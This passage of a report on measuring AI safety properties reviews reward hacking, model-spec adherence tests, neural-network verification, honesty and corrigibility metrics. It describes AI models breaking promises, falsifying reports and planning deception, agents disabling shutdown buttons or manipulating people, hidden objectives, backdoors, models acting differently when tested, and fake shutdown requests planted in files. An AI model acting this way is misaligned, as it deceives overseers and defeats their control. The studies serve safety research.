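*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their main theorem: if the available policies include an open set (roughly, some policy and every small adjustment to it), an unhackable pair of reward functions must rank all the policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because total reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Unless both sets of weights reward the same changes in these frequencies, some small adjustment to the policy raises one total and lowers the other.

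With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist, except in a degenerate case that the 2026 paper found missing from the original theorem. But most modern reinforcement learners adjust the probabilities of their actions gradually, so nearly every proxy for them is hackable, and the definition is of little use for ranking proxies. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it too restrictive.

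*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the alternative definition from *Correlated Proxies*. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and hacking occurs if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Suppose the reference robot cleans each room half the time, for a true reward of 1.5. A robot that cleans only the rooms the proxy rewards earns a true reward of 1 if the proxy covers the attic alone and 2 if it covers the attic and the bedroom, so only the attic-only proxy leads to hacking. The differences from the reference robot's true reward, −0.5 and +0.5, could also rank the two proxies, although they depend on the choice of reference policy.

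A bad result doesn't always mean the specification was at fault. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar theorem for systems that have the right reward function but plan with an inaccurate model of their environment.

### Do language models follow their developers' documents?

Some developers publish long documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, that describe in ordinary language how their models should behave. Researchers don't need to write a reward function to test whether the models comply, but somebody has to judge the answers.

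*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) split the documents of three developers into 118 statements, used GPT-4.1 to write 20 test prompts for each statement, and tested 16 models. The main score measures how well each developer's model follows that developer's document, with the same model as judge. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64, but the model, the document and the judge all differ between these scores. The researchers also chose prompts to draw out both good and bad responses, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that a model complies 80% of the time in ordinary use.

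To account for differences between documents, Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested models on both their own developer's document and a rival's. They turned each rule into four prompts, from a direct request to an adversarial one. GPT-4o scored 12.3 points higher on Claude's constitution than on OpenAI's own Model Spec. But Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model unconnected with either document, also scored 12.3 points higher on the constitution, and two other unconnected models scored about 8 points higher. The constitution was easier to satisfy in this test. After an adjustment for difficulty, none of the three models with a document from their own developer had a clear advantage on that document. Ahmed and colleagues used an earlier version of the Model Spec, so these figures don't apply exactly to their study, but a difference in difficulty of that size could account for the whole gap they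 found between Anthropic and OpenAI.

Rhodes and Singer also had judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI score the same answers. The models' order barely changed, but one model's score varied by up to 0.216 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is good evidence that such a test can rank language models on a fixed set of rules, and that a single score, such as "85% compliant", means little unless the reader knows which judge gave it.

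OpenAI's own test uses 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, report these compliance rates:

| Model | Compliant responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |

GPT-5 Thinking was the judge and also scored highest. With 596 prompts, chance could easily produce a gap of two points, and fewer than three prompts per clause are too few to show much about any one clause. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such requests occur.

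Rhodes and Singer, by contrast, report that GPT-4o broke 70.7% of the Model Spec's hard constraints, counting a constraint as broken if any of its prompts produced a violation. GPT-4o committed violations on 36.2% of the individual prompts. Their prompts included adversarial ones, while OpenAI's were everyday requests, so both studies may be right about GPT-4o even though it looks fairly obedient in only one of them. On a matched set of prompts, the newer GPT-5.5 still broke hard constraints 31.7% of the time, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o and 22% to 23% for two Claude models.

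### When the document is at fault

A model can fail these tests because the document's requirements are impossible to meet. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) extracted 405 rules from the Model Spec and confirmed five conflicts between them. One rule is that the model shouldn't change parts of a text that the user didn't ask it to change, and another is that code should run. If a user submits code with a syntax error and asks the model only to add explanatory comments and return nothing but code, no response satisfies both rules.

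Translating the document into logic would make it easier to check for conflicts, but Xie and colleagues argue that it would lose distinctions such as those between "may", "should" and "must". They kept the rules in English and used a language model to look for conflicts. The model proposed 13 conflicts, and people confirmed five of them, at a cost of $11.12 per confirmed conflict. The method can find conflicts cheaply, but it can't show that none remain.

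Ambiguity is harder to count. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, using scenarios that force a choice between two values. Three AI judges read the whole document and assessed each response. They agreed only moderately (0.42, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), often because they interpreted the document differently. In the scenarios that divided the models most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough.

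A judge can also apply the wording too literally. The Model Spec told models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and a disclaimer. Ahmed and colleagues found that judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. Anthropic says it doesn't intend its constitution as "a rigid legal document" and keeps strict rules for a few high-stakes behaviours. A Claude model may therefore lose marks under rule-by-rule scoring for using the judgement its developer wanted.

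It can also be unclear whether developers have tested a behaviour described in their documents, according to GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*. The system card for GPT-5.3 Codex, for example, discusses destructive actions on data but doesn't clearly evaluate whether the model stops to ask for approval when it should.

### The four tests applied to specifiability

| Measure | Exact? | Computable on real systems? | Same meaning across kinds of system? | Tracks real failures? |
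|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks expressible | yes, given an environment and a way of sampling tasks | in small environments | only for systems that learn from rewards | weakly, since random tasks aren't the ones people care about |
| Description length | yes, given a language | any one statement is easy to count, but the shortest may be impossible to find | no, the languages differ | no, a short statement may leave out something important |
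| Number of questions | yes, given a list of candidate rules and the questions allowed | yes, if the list is known | only if the systems choose from the same list | only if the right rule is on the list |
| EPIC or STARC distance | yes, given both reward functions and the situations or environment | only where somebody can write down the true reward | only for systems with reward functions | yes, if the "true" reward is right |
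| Hackability | yes, given both reward functions and the policies | rarely, for the same reason | only for systems with reward functions | poorly, since it flags nearly every proxy |
| Adherence score | only as exact as the document and the judge | yes | only for systems that answer in ordinary language | failures on the tested prompts, if the document is sound |

None of these measures covers expressibility, cost and faithfulness together. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, discusses a related property, steerability, which is how far people can change a running system's behaviour in predictable ways through simple interventions. He thinks it can be defined and measured, but only "with great mathematical effort". He also describes a hypothetical proof-writing tool that correctly proves a weaker statement than the mathematician wanted. The tool would score perfectly on adherence, because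 the fault is in what it was asked to do.

People could still compare different kinds of systems on one shared task. For the two pumps, a logic-based learner could receive the requirement as a clause in its background knowledge, a reinforcement learner as a reward function with memory, and a language model as a sentence. Testers could record how many hours similar people needed to write each version and how often each trained system left the wrong number of pumps running. A system that took less time to specify and made fewer errors would be easier to specify for that task. If it took less time but made more errors, neither system would rank above the other.

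## Can verifiability be measured?

Counting how often a trained system leaves the wrong number of pumps running covers only the cases somebody tested. Verification settles whether the system can ever break its specification. A hospital might require that changing a patient's record from "no asthma" to "asthma" never lowers the predicted risk. Logistic regression meets this requirement if its asthma weight is zero or more, so a person can check it by reading one number. In a neural network, the effect of asthma can depend on everything else in the record, so checking the requirement means ruling out a violation for every possible patient.

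Both of the original pneumonia models would presumably have failed, and a single patient could have shown it. The difference between them matters after a repair, when the hospital wants to know that no violation remains. Verification is how to find this out for one system and one specification, and verifiability is how feasible such verification is. People could try to measure verifiability by the computational complexity of the problem, the share of problems that existing tools solve, or the length of the proofs.

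### What complexity theory can compare

Most networks that researchers verify contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a network can violate a specification is NP-complete. Given an input that causes a violation, anyone can confirm it quickly by running the network. But a method that always found such inputs quickly would also solve a large class of other problems for which nobody has a fast method, because people can translate those problems into questions about whether a network violates a specification.

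Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test networks that encode logic puzzles in this way. A puzzle asks for true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions, such as "p or q or not r". With 1 for true and 0 for false, this condition can become the unit

ReLU(r − p − q)

which outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. The inputs solve the puzzle if the units for all the conditions output 0. Two more units per input rule out values between 0 and 1. The largest puzzles have 100 variables and up to 500 conditions, so the network needs only 700 hidden units, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of values to consider.

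A logic program can encode the same puzzle, with one rule for each way to meet a condition:

- c1 :- p
- c1 :- q
- c1 :- not r
- solved :- c1, c2, c3 (and so on for the other conditions)

Deciding whether any set of input facts makes "solved" true is the same problem as before. Unrestricted logic programs are harder to analyze because they can express any computation, and no method can answer every question about what arbitrary computations do. Datalog leaves out the features that give logic programs this power, so a run on a given set of facts always ends.

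A complexity class describes how worst-case effort grows over an infinite family of problems. One pneumonia network and one specification make up a single problem, which may be easy or hard whatever its family's class, so the class can't rank two particular systems. It can distinguish between families whose classes differ. For example, the robust radius of a linear classifier has a simple formula, and Ladner and colleagues mention that fast verification algorithms exist for two-level lattice networks.

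### How a verifier reaches an answer

A tiny network sends its input x to two ReLUs and subtracts one result from the other, so its output is always 0. Suppose a verifier has to prove this for every x from 0 to 1.

The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks only the lowest and highest value each unit can take. Each unit outputs a value between 0 and 1, so the method bounds their difference between −1 and 1. This bound is correct but useless, because the method doesn't track that both units receive the same x.

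Linear bound propagation places each unit's output between two linear functions of x. For x from 0 to 1, both units output exactly x, so the method correctly gives x − x = 0.

It has more trouble if x can be anything from −1 to 1, because a ReLU bends at 0 and no single line matches it. The tightest line above it is (x + 1)/2, and x/2 is a valid line below it. The difference between the two units is therefore at most

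(x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2

and at least −1/2, by the same reasoning.

A complete verifier splits the problem at the bend and treats each side separately. If x is positive, both units output x, and if x is negative, both output 0, so the difference is 0 in either case.

| Method | Bounds for x from 0 to 1 | Bounds for x from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Linear bounds | 0 | −1/2 to 1/2 |
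| Linear bounds with one split | 0 | 0 |

Given enough time, a complete verifier always reaches an answer, at least in exact arithmetic, whereas a tool that only computes bounds may return "unknown". But each bent unit can double the number of cases, so fifty could produce 2⁵⁰, about a quadrillion, although good bounds let a verifier discard most of these early. The strongest current tools combine fast linear bounds with splitting into cases.

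The result also depends on how somebody writes the network down. Anyone who noticed that the two units do the same thing could replace the whole network with the constant 0, and then even interval bounds would be exact. Ladner and colleagues describe a program called ReluSplitter that does the opposite. It rewrites a network so that the outputs stay the same but verification becomes harder. For x from 0 to 1, for instance, a unit that outputs x could become

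1/2 + ReLU(x − 1/2) − ReLU(1/2 − x)

which also equals x but contains two units that bend. The original and the rewritten network are equally safe, yet they differ in verifiability.

### A competition for verifiers

VNN-COMP, a competition held every year since 2020, has the largest public record of what verifiers can do. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost, and the time limits for one set of problems add up to at most about six hours. A tool earns 10 points for proving a property or finding a real counterexample, gets nothing for giving no answer, and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

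Many of the properties require local robustness, meaning that no small change to an image alters its label. Others require a collision-avoidance network to give suitable advice in certain situations, or a controller to keep an aircraft stable.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report the results for seven tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main track, or 95%. One set of easy problems about sentences made up 40% of that track, and without it the share falls to 92%. Here are six of the sets, with the results for α,β-CROWN and for PyRAT, which came third:

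| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | α,β-CROWN solved | PyRAT solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 30 | 100% | 91% |
| Logic puzzles | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100% | 59% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 99.5% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% | 41.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% | 43% |
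| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 100% | 78% |

Three tools solved every logic puzzle, although proofs that verification is hard usually rely on such puzzles. Network size isn't a good guide to difficulty either, since α,β-CROWN did better on the network with 138 million parameters than on transformers about 2,000 times smaller.

That doesn't mean the large network is more verifiable, because some of its 18 problems let only a single pixel change. For the transformers and the CIFAR-100 classifiers, the people who proposed the problems had removed images that a simpler method could already verify. Levine's hypothetical proof-writing tool has the reverse problem. Its pass rate is high because its benchmark is full of short, formulaic problems, but its user needs one difficult lemma. In both cases, the share solved mostly reflects the choice of problems.

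The share also changes when the tools improve. When researchers first tried to verify the collision-avoidance networks, the problems took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 problems on the same networks with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 tools and 3,618 problems, and α,β-CROWN won again. The competition also introduced a more expressive specification language, which can state requirements that compare two runs of the same network. The hospital's asthma requirement is one of these, since it compares the predicted risk for one patient with and without asthma.

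### Comparing two networks with one tool

VNN-COMP keeps the networks fixed and ranks the tools. To compare the verifiability of networks, researchers have to do the reverse. One set of results in Ladner and colleagues' report comes close. Konstantin Kaulen had trained image classifiers to be easy to certify, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. These are his CIFAR-10 networks:

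| Largest change per colour value | Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | ordinary | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | ordinary | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

At 2/255, the wide network is less verifiable in the sense that the same tool, given the same property, images and time limit, fails to decide more than twice as many cases. The difference disappears at 8/255, so these results don't show that wide networks are less verifiable in general.

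The undecided cases also affect the comparison of robustness. At 2/255, the ordinary network's robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%, while the wide network's is between 60.3% and 74.6%. The ordinary network has the larger proved share, but the wide one may be more robust.

Kaulen's networks also show that verifiability depends partly on training. Several training methods make networks easier to verify but sometimes less accurate. A claim about the verifiability of "neural networks" therefore has to specify the training method.

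### Proofs that are wrong

A verifier is software and can have bugs. The 2025 competition included 50 problems that each had a hidden counterexample, so "the property holds" was always the wrong answer. CORA gave that answer 18 times and NeuralSAT 12 times. α,β-CROWN, whose developers had proposed the problems, found a counterexample in all 50.

Rounding causes further trouble. Verifiers usually model exact arithmetic, but computers round, and Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, once with a strict check of counterexamples and once with a tolerance of one millionth. On the CIFAR-100 problems, the tool NNV answered "holds" for 190 of 200 and came first under the strict check. With the tolerance, 19 of those answers counted as wrong and its score fell to 0.

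In 2026 the organisers changed the rules to require a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly. If its output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since cases very close to the boundary can still change with the details of the computation.

A share of solved problems depends on trusting the tool. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but there is no such simple way to check a tool's report that none exists. Kaulen and colleagues want the competition eventually to require tools to output a proof in those cases.

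### The length of a proof

If verifiers output proofs, people could measure their length. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues did this for small transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. They proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy and compared the computation each proof required with how close its bound came to the true accuracy.

One way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every input. For a model that takes four numbers from 0 to 63, that means 64⁴ cases, or about 16.8 million. The result is exact, but the proof is long, and the method would be impractical for a larger task. A shorter proof has to use some fact about how the model works, such as that it attends more to larger numbers. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and that more accurate understanding gave tighter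 bounds on accuracy. Their main obstacle was that small approximation errors without a pattern add up across the parts of a model, so a short proof can give a very weak bound.

Wilson Wu and colleagues then applied the idea to small networks trained on the multiplication tables of finite groups (sets of operations, such as the ways to reorder five objects). Their proof ran about three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. This is progress, but a threefold speedup is small for networks this simple.

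Proof length depends on the accuracy being guaranteed, so each system has a curve rather than a single number, and two systems' curves can cross. Network A might need 1,000 steps to guarantee 80% accuracy and a million to guarantee 95%, while network B needs 10,000 for either. A is then more verifiable at 80% accuracy, and B is more verifiable at 95%.

The known proofs also give only an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof. A's proof may take a million steps just because nobody has understood A yet. The length also depends on the proof language, much as the length of a specification depends on its language. If the proof language has a rule for "these two units are identical", the proof that x − x = 0 takes one line.

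### Guarantees about the outside world

All of these proofs concern a model's outputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes extending them to a system's effects. Besides a specification and a verifier, this requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions change its surroundings. The guarantee can be a proof that no harm occurs in the world model, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that becomes reliable with enough computing.

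The argument for this approach is that testing is not enough to rule out unsafe behaviour. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of release. A system could also contain a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find, or recognise a test and behave differently during it. The proposal cites bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures helped reduce failures to less than 0.4% per decade.

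The weak point is the world model. Suppose a proof limits the probability of harm to one in a million if the world model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. The overall limit is then

0.000001 + 0.01 ≈ 1%

so the proof contributes almost nothing to it. The proposal asks for world models that cover every relevant effect and err on the side of caution. That makes the guarantee more trustworthy but harder to obtain, because a cautious model includes harms that could never happen, just as interval bounds included outputs that the tiny network could never produce.

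Guarantees based on different world models are also hard to compare. A limit of one in a million from a crude model may give less assurance than a limit of one in a thousand from a careful model. Similarly, in differential privacy, a small ε that covers only a single trip can protect a person less than a larger ε that covers all their trips.

Others doubt that such proofs are feasible. *Science of Safe AI* reports that formal verification has serious trouble with large systems and often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because nobody can write those as formulas. A year before the proposal, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) concluded in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that existing methods don't achieve provable guarantees for learned components. They noted that traditional methods already struggle with ordinary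 programs of a few thousand lines. They also thought perfection was an unrealistic goal for machine learning, because failures are too easy to find and people sometimes disagree about the right answer.

Bensalem and colleagues recommend statistical guarantees instead. Each input would count in proportion to how often it occurs in use, and engineers would work out how the failure rates of components combine into a rate for the whole system. Like the later proposal, this approach accepts bounds on a probability. It depends on knowing which inputs will occur, while the later proposal depends on a sound world model. A powerful AI system could invalidate either by changing its surroundings.

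As of mid-2026, neither approach could give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most capable models. Proofs about the software around a model, such as the code that confines it, are a more realistic goal.

### When AI systems write the proofs

Proofs are becoming easier to write because AI systems can now help. Levine calls mathematicians who work with AI systems on discoveries and proofs "industrial", and notes that their results often include a formal proof that a machine can check.

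If people measured verifiability in hours of expert work, many systems would become more verifiable as these tools improved, even if the systems themselves stayed the same. AI agents may find shorter proofs than people have, but the number of steps in the shortest possible proof doesn't depend on who writes it.

AI systems can also write verifiers. Researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to produce the verifier Vibecheck in two months. It came second at VNN-COMP 2026, ahead of tools that research groups had developed for years. As AI systems write more verifiers, it becomes more important that these verifiers output proofs that a small, trusted program can check.

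Buyers could also verify a language model's output instead of the model itself. If the model writes a short program that calculates drug doses and a proof that the dose never exceeds a maximum, the hospital can check the proof without examining how the model works. Levine reports a related case in which an automated pipeline writes machine-checked proofs that pairs of short programs will cooperate.

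None of this shows that anyone has proved the right statement. For safety, the statement is often the hardest part, whereas in mathematics people can often agree on what a theorem says before anyone proves it. In VNN-COMP, a specification describes a counterexample, and the property counts as proved if none exists, so a mistake in the specification can make a proof succeed. Suppose a hospital's network takes weights in kilograms, but the specification describes patients who weigh between 40,000 and 120,000 because somebody wrote it in grams. If the specification also limits inputs to the range the network accepts, no patient fits it, and a verifier can immediately prove that no such patient gets an overdose.

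Real problems have subtler gaps. The sentence filters in VNN-COMP are meant to recognise questions about whether a chatbot is human, or requests for medical advice. Their designers collected rewordings of each sentence, converted them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew a box around those lists. The verifier checks whether the filter gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A new rewording can fall outside the box, and a proof doesn't cover the language model that converts sentences into numbers. The 100% in the earlier table therefore means that the tool settled every question about the boxes, many of them by finding a counterexample. It is little evidence of how well the filters work in conversations.

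### The four tests applied to verifiability

| Measure | Exact? | Computable on real systems? | Same meaning across kinds of system? | Tracks real failures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity class | yes, for a family of systems | no, a single system has no useful class | yes, but networks and logic programs can share a class | no |
| Share solved in a fixed time | yes, given the problems, tool, computer and time limit | yes, for small and some medium-sized networks | only with the same property and equally good tools | only failures the specification describes |
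| Proof length for a given tightness | yes, given a proof language | only an upper limit, from the best known proof | only with the same property and proof language | only failures the specification describes |

The share solved is the most useful of these for choosing between two systems. A hospital could write down 20 requirements, run the best available tools on both pneumonia models for the same time, and record how many requirements the tools proved, refuted or left undecided. Only the undecided requirements count against a model's verifiability, while refuted ones count against its safety. For example, the original logistic regression would have been perfectly verifiable on the asthma requirement even though it made a dangerous error there.

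Current tools could probably check a network from the 1990s for the asthma pattern, which removes part of the reason for rejecting the network. But the team also feared patterns nobody had thought to look for, and a verifier can't check for those until the hospital thinks of them and writes them down as requirements.

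## Do interpretability, honesty, corrigibility and goal-directedness have usable metrics?

The main argument for interpretable models is that people can find unexpected faults by reading them, as the pneumonia team did. But it is harder to measure how interpretable a model is than to check whether it meets a requirement. Honesty, corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) and goal-directedness are about as hard to measure as interpretability.

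### Interpretability

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton complained that researchers called models interpretable without defining the word and meant different things by it. Some meant that a person could follow the whole model, others that somebody could explain its outputs afterwards. A year later, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim defined interpretability in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms, but two people can apply that definition to the same model and disagree. In September 2026, Levine still described interpretability informally, as how far researchers can understand how a system represents concepts internally.

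The best-known formal definition measures a computer's effort instead of a person's. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Pablo Barceló and colleagues compare families of models by how hard it is to answer questions about single verdicts. Family A is more interpretable than family B on a question Q if

complexity of Q for A < complexity of Q for B

One such question is which features form a smallest sufficient reason, meaning a set of a patient's features, as small as possible, that guarantees the model's verdict whatever the other features are. Suppose a linear model gives 3 points for being over 65, 2 for low blood pressure and 1 each for cough and fever, and rates a patient high risk at 4 points or more. For a patient with all four features, age and blood pressure already guarantee 5 points, and no single feature is enough, so those two are a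 smallest sufficient reason. A computer can find such a set quickly, even with thousands of features, by adding the most influential features first and stopping when the rest can't change the verdict.

| Question about a verdict | Linear models | Decision trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | fast | fast | no known fast method |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason for it? | fast | no known fast method | no known fast method |
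| If only some features are known, how many of the possible patients get it? | no known fast method | fast | no known fast method |

Neural networks are never easier than linear models or decision trees, which fits the common view of them. Neither of those two ranks above the other, because each is easier on one question.

A computer can quickly answer questions about a model that no person could take in, such as a linear model with 10,000 weights. But a doctor may need only the answer, which can be short. If a doctor had asked what would reverse an asthmatic patient's low-risk verdict, the answer might have been "no asthma", which would have exposed the error. Still, as with verification, a complexity class can't rank two particular models.

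Other researchers test people directly. Leech and colleagues relied on a study with 16 participants, but Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). Participants saw models that predicted apartment prices. The models gave the same predictions but differed in how many features they used and whether people could see their workings. People were better at predicting the output of a visible model with few features. But those who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This is a serious problem for a hospital that wants readable models in order to catch errors, because a model can do well on the usual measure of readability, how well people predict its output, even when its errors are harder to catch.

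Shared benchmarks could make interpretability claims easier to compare, but many rank interpretability methods rather than models. In 2025, four teams investigated a language model that its trainers had secretly taught to exploit flaws in the scoring used to train chatbots. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released a copy of this model for testing auditing techniques. Because they know the model's hidden objective, they can check whether a technique finds it.

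As in the competition for verifiers, everyone works on the same model, so a high score reflects the technique rather than the model. To compare models, researchers would have to hide the same objective in two of them and give similar auditors the same tools and time. Even then, a planted objective may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

### Honesty

A false statement isn't a lie if the speaker believes it. Tests that only count true answers therefore can't separate honesty from knowledge, which may be why TruthfulQA scores correlated so closely with general ability.

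Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues separated the two in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). In their definition, a system S deceives a person T about a statement φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T to believe φ.
2. φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

The definition of belief is based on behaviour, which avoids arguments about whether machines have minds. Roughly, a system S believes a statement φ if it acts as it would after observing that φ is true, and would act differently after observing that φ is false. Suppose a chatbot tells a nurse that a dose of 50 mg is safe when the limit is 5 mg. If it also uses 50 mg when it plans the patient's treatment, it believes its claim and has made an error. If it keeps to 5 mg in the plan, it doesn't believe its claim, which meets the third condition.

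Applying the definition exactly requires a causal model of the system, the listener and what each would have done in other circumstances. Nobody has one for a large language model in ordinary use, so tests approximate the definition. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by Richard Ren and colleagues, asks a model a question neutrally and treats the answer as its belief. It then asks again in a situation that gives the model a reason to answer differently. An answer that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, and a separate accuracy score compares the belief with the truth. Larger models were more accurate on this test but not more honest.

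Suppose two models each give 30 false answers to 100 questions under pressure. When asked the same 30 questions neutrally, the first repeats 28 of its false answers, while the second answers 28 correctly. Both are 70% accurate under pressure, but the first tells 2 lies and the second tells 28.

The weak point is the neutral question, because a model may answer it inconsistently, or dishonestly too. Repeating the question and dropping inconsistent answers deals with the first problem, but doesn't help with a model that gives the same false answer every time.

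Promises avoid this difficulty because a log of the model's actions shows whether it kept them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses a promise to test checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task.

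Before the test, the team trained copies of each checkpoint on invented documents about the grader, the automatic process that scores a model's work in training. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), gives the share of promises broken:

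| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The early checkpoint looks more honest in the first column, and the late one looks more honest in the second. Each figure comes from about 300 runs, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. A single honesty score for the late checkpoint would mostly reflect what it had learned about the grader. The team found a similar pattern in a second test that pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

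A broken promise could also be a change of mind. In one transcript the team published, the model's written reasoning included a plan to make the promise and then break it, which is clearly deception. But the team picked that transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how many of the broken promises were planned.

### Corrigibility

Nate Soares and colleagues set out the usual conditions in 2015. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists them, a corrigible agent:

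1. tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
2. doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them
3. tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break
4. preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes

These conditions are hard to build into an agent that maximises a score. Suppose the agent gets 10 points for finishing a task and 0 if it is shut down, and there is a 20% chance that somebody presses the shutdown button. If the agent leaves the button alone, it gets 0.8 × 10 = 8 points on average. If disabling the button carries a 1-point penalty, the agent gets 10 − 1 = 9 points by doing so, and it therefore disables the button.

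The designer could award the agent 10 points for being shut down. The agent then leaves the shutdown button alone, but if the button breaks and repairing it would lose the agent 1 point, the agent has no reason to repair it. If the designer awards 15 points, the agent gains by getting somebody to press the button, perhaps by frightening them. Soares and colleagues found that a proposal of this kind gave the agent no incentive to keep its button working.

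Later work has formalized parts of the idea. In *Human Control* (2023), Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt define "shutdown instructability", which roughly requires that the agent obey an instruction to shut down, that people remain able to tell when to give one, and that shutting down itself be safe. They prove that an agent with this property avoids harming its user. The second condition depends on the people as well as the agent, so the same software could meet it with an alert operator but not with a distracted one.

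*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent five separate goals in strict order: deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, having little side effect, and doing the task. The total score is a weighted sum

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + w₃U₃ + w₄U₄ + w₅U₅

with weights so far apart that no gain on lower goals makes up for a loss on a higher one. If each goal scored either 0 or 1, weights of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 would be enough, since the last four add up to only 15. The paper proves that such an agent is exactly corrigible in a simple one-round game with an off switch. It also bounds the probability of a violation when the agent has learned each goal with a small error.

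With the weights above, the other four goals can outweigh deference if the agent underestimates a loss of deference by more than a sixteenth. Today's chatbots don't maximise five separate goals, and nobody knows how large the errors would be if they did. The paper also proves that corrigibility and overall benefit are logically independent, so even a perfect corrigibility score wouldn't show that a system is beneficial.

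*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) measured whether agents running on real models stop when told to, which is a much simpler property. The study inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of agents doing programming work and noted what the model did next. Seven models faced six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator.

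The team also ran a smaller version without the signature check, and hid fake shutdown requests in files the agents read, where the right response was to carry on. These are the results on Terminal-Bench 2, one of the three sources of recordings:

| Model | Genuine requests not obeyed, with signature check | Genuine requests not obeyed, without it | Fake requests obeyed, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
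| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
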